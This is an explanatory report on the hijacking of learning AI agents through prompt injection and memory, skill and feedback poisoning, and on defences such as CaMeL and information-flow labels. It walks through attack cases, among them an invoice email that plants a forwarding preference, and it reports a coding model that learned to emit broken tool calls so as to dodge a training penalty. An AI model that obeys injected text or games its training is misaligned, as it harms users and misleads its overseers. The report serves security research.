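# Hijacking of AI systems that keep learning, and the architecture needed to resist it

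## What it means to hijack an AI system that keeps learning

Hijacking an AI system means getting it to act for someone who has no authority over it. The usual target is an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools it can act with, such as email, a browser, code or payments. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: perception, which takes in web pages, emails and files; a language model, which interprets this material and plans; a memory; and the tools that carry out the plan. An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it ought to follow. Untrusted data is anything the agent reads that someone other than a principal could have written, which includes most of the inbox for an agent that handles email.

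Suppose an office agent can access its user's email, calendar and payments, and remembers past work. An invoice arrives by email with a false claim that the user likes to have invoices forwarded to a certain address, which belongs to an outsider. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain what memory changes. An agent without memory that acts on the claim may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may also save the claim as a user preference and leak every later invoice. The attacker only had to send an email, without breaking into any system, because the agent used permissions that its user had given it.

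An autonomously learning system changes its behaviour after deployment by learning from experience. It does this by storing memories, saving skills or updating its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without anyone reviewing each change. Because these changes persist, one malicious email can keep causing harm indefinitely.

### What hijacking is not

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a narrower definition in its January 2025 post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In agent hijacking, an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. CAISI classes this as a type of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are placed in data that an agent reads while doing its task. The invoice email fits this definition.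 The wider definition is still useful because an attacker can steer a learning system without any instructions. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), an attacker used ordinary documentation to plant false records of "successful" past work, which the agent then imitated on later tasks.

In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user persuades a model to ignore its own safety rules. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection works by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. Usage remains unsettled, and Willison also objected when an earlier NIST taxonomy filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The distinction matters for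 defence. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something the model's maker forbids. In the invoice case, the user is the victim, and forwarding an invoice is an ordinary task for an office agent, so a filter for forbidden content would not catch it.

Theft of a model differs from both. A thief who copies the weights can run the copy at will, but the owner's system keeps working for the owner.

An agent can also act badly without an attacker. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, keeps training its coding model Composer on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one way this went wrong in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A tool call is a structured request from a model for surrounding software to do something, and the team at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid one. With no outsider involved, the model learned to emit broken calls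 on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so escaped the penalty.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes this sort of misbehaviour from attacks through adversarial data and from deliberately planted backdoors in models. It also sets aside the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The request groups training-time and run-time attacks together, whereas NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks on generative AI as separate classes. The single group is more useful for a system that keeps learning, because the same invoice email can be run-time input one day and training material the next.

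### Why agents built on language models are exposed

CAISI attributes the exposure to how developers build these agents. The developer's trusted instructions and the data for the task generally go into the model together, as "a unified input". For the office agent, that input contains the developer's rules, the user's request to deal with the morning's mail, anything supplied from memory, and the invoice email. The model responds with more text, which may include a tool call that the surrounding software carries out. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, and training can make a model less likely to obey what is between the marks, but the model may still obey it.

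Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Current language models don't separate instructions from data as firmly, so designs such as CaMeL try to build that separation into the software around the model.

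Ordinary access control offers limited protection because, when the agent forwards the invoice, the mail server receives a valid request from an account that is allowed to send mail. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI search company's reply to NIST's request, argues that many existing security mechanisms were designed for software with a narrow scope and largely deterministic behaviour. Neither description fits an agent that reads arbitrary email and decides what to do about it.

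### How one exposure becomes a lasting one

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, make the difference between static and learning agents exact. They write an agent's state as $S = (\theta, M)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $M$ for its external memory. A static agent begins every session in the same state, so a hijack ends when the session does. What they call a self-evolving agent goes through an update between sessions:

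$$S_{j+1} = F(S_j, C_j)$$

Here $C_j$ is the record of session $j$, and $F$ is the procedure that turns that record into the next state. The attacker has no access to $S$ but doesn't need it, because the invoice email is part of $C_j$, which $F$ uses to update $S$. This is also why the paper considers it insufficient to filter each session's input on its own.

Stored memory is the simplest thing for $F$ to change. In the setup that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the software writes a record of each session to the memory system when the session ends. Before the next session, it fetches entries that seem relevant and places them beside the user's new request. In between, the memory system may summarise entries, merge them or link them to others. A stranger's claim can therefore come back as a note about the user, with no record of who wrote it. None of the five memory systems tested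 was immune to memory poisoning, in which malicious content is stored so that it affects later sessions. The victim may be someone other than the person who received the malicious content. In an example from Yang, He and colleagues, a company support agent saves a "what worked" note from a poisoned web page while handling one ticket, then applies the note days later to a different user's ticket.

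Products with this kind of memory are already on sale. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes over past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganises the memory. Customers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. The product learns autonomously under the first setting, but not under the second, provided the reviewer actually checks each change.

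A system may also distil its experience into skills, which are saved procedures or rules that it retrieves for similar tasks. The office agent might turn a month of paperwork into a procedure for handling invoices that includes the forwarding step. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this conversion in two systems, with an attacker who could influence the experience records but could not touch the skill library. In a test on matched tasks, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still worked after the researchers deleted the poisoned records, because the skills are stored separately. An AI judge also flagged the finished skills much less often than the records behind them. However, one model did all the extracting, selecting and judging, and an attack counted as a success when the system selected a skill that the study's detectors flagged, whether or not an agent would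 then have done damage.

An attacker can also hijack a model by changing its weights, since some providers ask users to vote on a model's answers and then train on the votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could get a model to assert invented facts or write insecure code after its next round of training. Such a change affects everyone who uses the updated model. The experiments used small models of about 7 billion parameters, and in a main setup a tenth of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. A single user of a popular service would struggle to supply that share. However, the paper cites research in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, and one person could easily supply a few hundred.

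Weight updates can also come quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. These tests should catch a model that has become worse at coding in general, but they might well miss one that has picked up a single bad habit in a narrow situation.

How hard the lesson is to remove also depends on where it is stored. As *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) notes, people can inspect, filter or delete entries in an external memory without changing the weights that all users share. A skill is harder to remove because someone has to trace it back to the record it came from. Weights contain no entry to delete, so in practice the operator restores an earlier version and loses whatever else the model had learned since.

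### What resistance requires

A system resists hijacking if untrusted data cannot cause an unauthorised high-impact action, either immediately or through what the system later learns. Because prevention can fail, the damage must also stay within known bounds when an attacker's text fools the model, and the people in charge must be able to restore the system afterwards.

A high-impact action is one that is hard to undo, reaches outside the system, or changes the system's goals, permissions, memory, code or weights. Saving the false preference about invoices is a high-impact action because it changes the system's memory. An agent that saves it has already failed, even if no invoice has gone to the wrong place yet.

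The word "unauthorised" matters because a useful agent has to let untrusted data influence some of what it does. An agent that pays bills, for example, has to take the amount, and often the account number, from a document that a stranger wrote. The user decided to pay this supplier, but the email must not be able to turn that decision into a standing instruction to copy in an outsider.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach. If the office agent can email only known contacts and has to ask before paying a new account, it may still learn a bad preference, but those limits prevent most of the harm.

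Restoring a hijacked system is hard. The drift in *MemoryGraft* continues until someone explicitly cleans or rebuilds the memory store, and the *SkillJack* result suggests that cleaning the obvious place may not be enough. Some product designs help. Claude's "dreaming" feature reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, builds a new memory from them and leaves the original intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. An operator can then go back to the original, as long as it isn't poisoned too. NIST asked how far anyone has got with undoing or rolling back the unwanted actions of deployed agents. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an invoice to an outsider.

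### Why "the model usually refuses" is a weaker claim

A low attack success rate (the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal) is good, but it only measures resistance to the attacks in the test. CAISI tested agents running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks against that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, and these results don't measure how current models would perform. But real attackers can also adapt, so the rate at which a model refuses last year's attacks is closer to an upper limit on its safety than to an estimate of it.

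Attackers can also try again. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If each attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success on every task. The refusals must therefore have been concentrated in cases where the model refused nearly every time, so it can reliably refuse some attacks on some tasks. The average doesn't show which ones, and CAISI found that the tasks differed widely in how much harm a success would do.

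A successful attack on a static agent affects one session, but an agent that keeps learning may carry the effects into every later session, even if it resists attacks equally often. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* offers a simple model of how this risk accumulates. If each contact with outside content has a chance $p$ of leaving a poisoned entry in memory, the chance of at least one such entry after $N$ contacts is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a thousand and the office agent reads 50 outside emails a day, that chance is about 63% after 20 working days and about 95% after 60. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the contacts are independent and that nobody ever detects or deletes a poisoned entry.

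Better refusal lowers $p$ and is worthwhile, but the owner of the office agent needs the invoices to stay where they are even when the model follows the instructions in the email.

### An older question, and the evidence for answering it

The question predates language-model agents. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute compiled in 2015, named security as one of four areas of research and defined it as "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". Several of its proposals are familiar today, including limited input and output channels, a second authorised person for certain critical decisions, and alarms that trip when a system modifies its own software beyond set limits. The survey proposed these mostly to contain a superintelligent system that might want to escape, but they also hinder an outsider trying to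 extract data such as invoices. It also noted that proving anything about a system is much harder when the system keeps changing itself through learning.

According to the survey, verification is only as strong as the assumptions beneath it, and every kind of evidence on hijacking has a similar limit. Theory can show that a whole class of attacks must fail, or that no defence of a certain type can succeed, but the result applies to a product only if the product matches the theory's assumptions. Researchers can use controlled experiments to show that an attack works and, by changing one thing at a time, find out why. A defence that withstands these experiments has been shown to work only against the attacks they tried. Tests of whole systems expose failures that arise between components, but the results apply to the configuration tested and may not hold after the next software update. Incidents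 in deployed products show whether hijacking happens outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often, because nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. Expert advice, standards and laws establish what experienced people think prudent and what builders owe to others, but a requirement can be sensible and binding without having been tested.

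## Designs that stop untrusted data from choosing actions

The strongest designs for agents borrow ideas that computer scientists have developed since the 1970s to keep ordinary software within limits even when someone tricks it.

### Ideas from older computer security

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) that had permission to write to a protected directory so it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the system's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output under the name of the billing file. The operating system checked only that the compiler was allowed to write there, so the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it holds permissions from one party, takes requests from another and has no way to distinguish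 whose authority it is using. An office agent that forwards invoices to an outsider has the same problem.

James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use data or equipment against the rules on who may do what. Attackers must be unable to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Nobody can test a large language model completely, so an agent's reference monitor has to be ordinary software between the model and its tools.

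In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that each program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. An agent that summarises an inbox, for example, shouldn't be able to make payments. Least privilege helps less when the job is dangerous, since an agent that pays bills needs the same permission an attacker wants.

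Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) attaches labels to data and orders the labels to determine where data may flow. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label at least as restrictive as both of theirs. Denning was mainly concerned with secrets, but the method also works for trust. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses it for both, with $U$ for untrusted and $S$ for secret. The invoice email has the label $\{U\}$, the user's bank balance has $\{S\}$, and a reply drafted from both has $\{U,S\}$. Because a result keeps the letters of its inputs, a model can't make the email's text trusted by rewriting it.

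### Noninterference for an agent

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see.

For an agent, let $t$ be the trusted input, such as the user's request, and let $u$ be the untrusted input, such as the morning's email. Let $A(t,u)$ be the protected actions that result, meaning the high-impact tool calls and their arguments. Noninterference requires that

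$$A(t,u) = A(t,u') \quad \text{for every } t, u \text{ and } u'$$

Two runs with the same trusted input and different untrusted input must produce the same protected actions. If someone swaps a legitimate invoice for a malicious one, the agent must still send the same emails, make the same payments and save the same things to memory.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them the definition has to compare probabilities. Garby and colleagues prove a version of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They let untrusted input affect whether a run finishes, but almost nothing else. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of each trusted outcome in two runs that differ only in untrusted input. These may add up to less than one, because some runs never finish. The condition is that some set of probabilities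 $\omega$, with a total of at most one, is at least as large as both $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every outcome. If both runs always finish, $\mu$ and $\nu$ must be identical. Otherwise, the difference between them has a limit:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2}$$

Here $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the two runs' chances of not finishing. If both are 2%, an attacker can change the probability of any trusted outcome by at most 2 percentage points.

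The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. It covers every program in LLMbda, including agents that write and run their own code, and doesn't assume that the model resists injections.

### Why a useful agent needs exceptions

Full noninterference would make the office agent useless for paying bills, because a £90 invoice and a £900 invoice should lead to different payments. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50.

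Such tasks need endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted after a person or a fixed check approves it. LLMbda has an explicit instruction for endorsement, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. In one example, a model that can't use tools sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject of a reply. With $n$ categories, the attacker controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits of trusted text, or 3 bits for eight categories. Endorsing an amount below £10,000, exact to the penny, would give the attacker about 20 bits, because there are a million possible values.

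Limiting how many bits untrusted data can pass to a system restricts what an attacker can express, but not the damage they can do. For example, the answer to "has the user approved this payment?" is a single bit, and a system should not take it from an email.

Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data can't be exploited to leak secrets, such as the user's bank balance. The proof doesn't show that the endorsed data are safe to act on, so preventing hijacking still depends on the designer's judgement about each endorsement.

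### Two models instead of one

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this pattern works. A privileged model takes the user's instructions, plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't use tools.

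If the privileged model read the quarantined model's answers, an injection could reach it through them. Ordinary software therefore stores each answer under a name and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can write a call that sends an email to `$VAR`, and the software fills in the address when it makes the call.

An injection can no longer add a step to the plan, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which the privileged model would use without detecting the error.

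### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, deals with that remaining problem. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It adds labels and rules to Willison's two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

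1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any untrusted data at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed form, such as a number or an email address.
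4. The interpreter gives every value a provenance label that records its sources and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policies are small Python functions that people write in advance.

The interpreter and its policies serve as the reference monitor. They do not check whether an email looks malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making it look innocent.

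### The office agent under CaMeL

Suppose the user writes: "Pay this morning's invoice from Northgate and send a copy to our accountant." Northgate is in the user's contacts, with its bank details, but the accountant isn't. The privileged model might write this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
mail    = find_email(contact="Northgate", date="today")
amount  = extract(mail, "amount due")
pay(payee="Northgate", amount=amount)

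thread  = search_email("accountant")
address = extract(thread, "the accountant's address")
send_email(to=address, attach=mail.invoice)
```

The invoice email again includes the false claim about forwarding. The privileged model never reads this claim, and the plan has no line that saves a preference, so the agent doesn't save one. The search for "accountant" may still turn up the same email, though, and the quarantined model may then return the outsider's address. By the last line of the plan, the interpreter holds these values:

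| Value | Source | Who may read it | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northgate" | The user's request | The user | It may name the payee |
| Amount due | The invoice email | The user and Northgate | It may set a payment to Northgate, up to a limit |
| Copy of the invoice | The invoice email | The user and Northgate | It may go to either reader, or to an address from the user or the contact list |
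| "Accountant's" address | The invoice email | The user and Northgate | It may not decide where the agent sends anything |

The interpreter makes the payment but blocks the call to `send_email`, because the address came from an email and the address's owner isn't allowed to read the invoice. The agent then has to ask the user for the accountant's address.

It would have had to ask even if the quarantined model had found the right address, because that address would also have come from an email. The label records only where a value came from, so the policy can't check whether the value is correct.

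In a system that keeps learning, the checks must also cover anything that writes to memory. If the software that records each session runs outside the interpreter, it could store the false preference even if the interpreter blocked the email. To prevent this, the system would have to store the labels with the data.

### What a correct plan can still get wrong

Now suppose the attacker leaves the addresses alone and changes the amount due from £90 to £900. The plan matches the user's request to pay this invoice, the payee is correct, and the policy allows the amount to come from the invoice, so the agent pays £900.

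A stricter policy would prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids an agent from sending money if untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount. But that rule would also block payment of every honest invoice. The owner could instead have the software compare the amount with a purchase order, or ask the user to approve it. Either check would be an endorsement, and its reliability would depend on how good the order records are or how carefully the user looks.

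Written text poses a similar problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message. The attacker might use the message to ask the boss to approve something.

An attacker can also use untrusted data to control which of the plan's existing steps an agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent's plan might include a step for closing a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to a site chosen by the attacker.

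They then tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a different model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both defences. Policies are hard to apply here because the interpreter receives only a click at certain coordinates, which might close a notice or delete a file.

CaMeL's guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference. CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, meaning the agent's actions stay within a plan made only from trusted information. Noninterference would also require that untrusted data not affect which planned actions the agent takes or their arguments. CaMeL leaves control of those effects to its policies.

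### Simpler designs

Many agents don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current class of language models. They recommend giving up some generality, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input can't trigger any consequential action. Of their six patterns, one is Willison's dual-model pattern and another, code-then-execute, is the type of design to which CaMeL belongs. The remaining four are simpler:

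| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data, though a malicious request can still select a wrong action from the set |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the arguments of those calls, such as the text of an email |
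| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a query, before the model writes a reply | Influence the query itself |

Map-reduce would suit the office agent if its task were to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A malicious file couldn't affect how the agent treated any other file. It could make the agent count it as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by sending a fake invoice.

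When the permitted tools are powerful, plan-then-execute offers less protection than it seems to. In another of the paper's cases, a file assistant commits to using only a command that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

These assessments come from reasoning through ten sample applications, not from attacking working versions of them. Reasoning is enough for the simplest patterns, because an injection in a file can't influence a model that never reads the file. It is less conclusive for patterns that depend on a well-chosen output format or plan.

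### When one agent instructs another

Companies often build systems in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a case of this with CaMeL.

The researchers built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A database agent fetched information about job applicants, a coordinator summarised it, and a notification agent had to send the summary to a colleague called Julie. They planted an injection in the database. CaMeL kept it from affecting the plans of the database agent and the coordinator. But the coordinator put the summary into its written instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated everything in that instruction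 as a request from its user, so it wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The paper calls this boundary laundering and proves that it can happen in any system where agents can pass on what their tools return, at least two agents form a hierarchy, and some tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has an agent below it, a user can ask it to include the tool's result in an instruction to the lower agent. If it has an agent above it, the higher agent can call it twice and include the result of the first call in the instruction for the second. Either way, untrusted data reach an agent as though its user had written them.

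Multi-CaMeL separates messages between agents into two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data, which is available to the receiving agent's program but hidden from its privileged model. The data keeps its labels, so policies still apply when the receiving agent uses it.

To test this, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, among several agents. They ran 949 injected tasks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering.

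The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never against GPT-5.5. The researchers point out that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that it removed a specific path that attacks had used. The proof and the tests cover hierarchies in which each agent has one superior, but not agents that share a memory or talk to each other as equals.

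### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so if the last step of a long plan breaks a rule, the agent has already carried out all the earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan before the agent starts.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of the states that the program could pass through, with a fork wherever the program might do one thing or another. It marks which tool the program calls in each state and whether the arguments depend on untrusted data. A model checker, a program that searches every path through such a map, then tests the plan against rules in a formal language. The rule about payments looks like this:

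$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one that may depend on untrusted data. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model a description of that path and prompts it for a better plan.

These rules can also cover the order of events, which CaMeL's policies can't easily do because they check one call at a time. A rule can require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it, or require the agent to eventually close every incident it opens. The office agent's owner might require the user's approval before any call that saves a preference. That rule wouldn't affect memory software that runs outside the plan.

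Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo in this form. Most of the rest depend on facts that become known only while the plan runs, such as who has access to a file. They also made seven unsafe versions of a plan for a security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what kinds of rule the method adds but is little evidence of how either system would perform against an attacker.

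### What the guarantee depends on

CaMeL's protection depends on how good its policies are. If a policy lets the agent send files to any address it finds in an email, the interpreter will send them to the outsider. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) argue that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They also point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as fully trusted, although a user may paste in text that came from an attacker. They suggest screening requests, writing policies in a central rule language and requiring more approval for riskier actions. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper supports them only with brief references to internal tests.

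Published tests provide little evidence about policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any, because choosing a set would have been arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues also left them out. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using GPT-5.2. CaMeL resisted 239 of 240 attacks without policies and all 231 with them. Separating the two models had already stopped nearly every attack, so the benchmark could hardly measure what the policies added. A fair test would need more attacks that, like the false amount, corrupt the data without changing the plan.

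The interpreter must also track labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. One involves code that doesn't run. Suppose a variable starts as "true" with a public label, and the program changes it to "false" unless the user's bank balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and the interpreter never updates the label. The variable now reveals that the balance is high but is still labeled public. LLMbda avoids this by stopping any run in which a secret determines whether the program changes public data.

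The other gap is in the software around CaMeL's interpreter. This software tries again when a plan fails, but it doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. An attacker who controls only an email can't write a plan that exploits either gap, but a privileged model might write a vulnerable one by accident. Multi-CaMeL's researchers acknowledge that their system inherits the problem with skipped lines.

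Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in the language they had verified. It tests its plan on an artificial version of the user's accounts until the plan works, then runs it once on the real ones. No outside data can influence the retries. The proof holds only if the tools label their results correctly, so a tool that marked web pages as trusted would break the guarantee.

Finally, the privileged model has to write the plan before any of the data has been read. This is easy for typical AgentDojo tasks, where an average plan has about five tool calls and four branches. It is harder for computer use, because the planner can't see the screens in advance. Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer use averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

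They also tried Fides, a related design from Microsoft that plans one step at a time while hiding the results of tool calls from the planner. It completed a similar share of tasks but used almost 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent, compared with about 1.9 times as many for the CaMeL version. Planning step by step gives the planner more chances to act, but it still can't react to the hidden results.

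### The cost in useful work

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, with no attacks, running each task three times. Utility was 67% without policies and 37.5% with them. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, but a second model showed a similar fall. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks.

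Separating the models lowers utility even with no policies. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program above it continued anyway.

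Foerster and colleagues report that their design for computer use retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but this understates the loss. The figure covers 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the defended agent solved 28%. They also report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, but they compare the defended agent's best of three attempts with the undefended agent's ordinary score. On the first attempt, the defended agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks that software could grade, while the undefended agent solved 60.

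Foerster and colleagues reply that the loss of utility will shrink as models get better at planning. In their tests, the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model for reading the screen. They add that an agent can draw up several plans at once, although this would still require a reliable way to choose the right one. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues offer some support for the prediction about better models. For the two strongest models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced utility on the maintenance tasks by 13.4 points instead of 21.6, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one additional point.

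Garby and colleagues instead let the planner make exceptions in advance. Randori can endorse particular pieces of data in its plan before it has seen anything from outside. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% with endorsement and 62.5% without, though the margins of error are again wide. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The comparison with CaMeL somewhat favors Randori, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and the researchers tested it only on banking.

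How much a better planner can help depends on what people ask their agents to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an email assistant should let untrusted data determine which actions it takes or in what order. That holds for paying an invoice or sending out a schedule, but not when a user says, "Do whatever the accountant's email asks." No planner, however capable, can plan that task without reading the email, so the user would have to either read the email and approve the steps or let its author direct the agent.

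## What theory says about learning from data an attacker can influence

CaMeL and similar designs control what an agent does during one task. A system that keeps learning also carries what it learned from each task into later ones, and an attacker who can't choose the agent's actions during a task may still be able to influence what it learns.

### Why safe sessions don't make a safe system

In slightly different notation, the update between sessions that Yang, He and colleagues describe is

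$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, E_t)$$

where $M_t$ is everything the system has learned by the start of session $t$, $E_t$ is its experience of that session and $U$ is the update procedure.

Suppose that every session satisfies noninterference, so that changing the untrusted data $u_t$ never changes the protected actions $A$. This condition compares sessions that start from the same $M_t$. But $u_t$ is also part of $E_t$, so a different email today can produce a different $M_{t+1}$, and tomorrow's actions depend on $M_{t+1}$. Untrusted data can therefore influence later protected actions whenever the learning software runs outside the protected actions.

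On Monday, the office agent reads the invoice with the false claim about forwarding, pays the right amount and forwards nothing. The memory software then summarises the session and saves the claim as a user preference. On Tuesday, the user writes, "Handle this invoice the way I like." The agent finds the preference in its own memory, which it trusts, and sends the invoice to the outsider. It would have done so whatever Tuesday's emails contained, so both sessions pass the test.

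The gap closes if $U$ obeys the same rule as $A$, so that untrusted data can't change the next state either. By induction, an attacker who has no influence on the first state has none on any session's actions or any later state. But such a system can't learn from anything a stranger wrote. The alternative is to let it learn and keep treating the result as untrusted, which requires provenance labels that outlast the session. *MemLineage* (2026) stores labels with each memory entry and contrasts this approach with Microsoft's Fides, where the labels disappear at the end of each run. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about CaMeL, which checks the arguments of tool calls only within a single run.

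### Attacks on learning and attacks on a finished model

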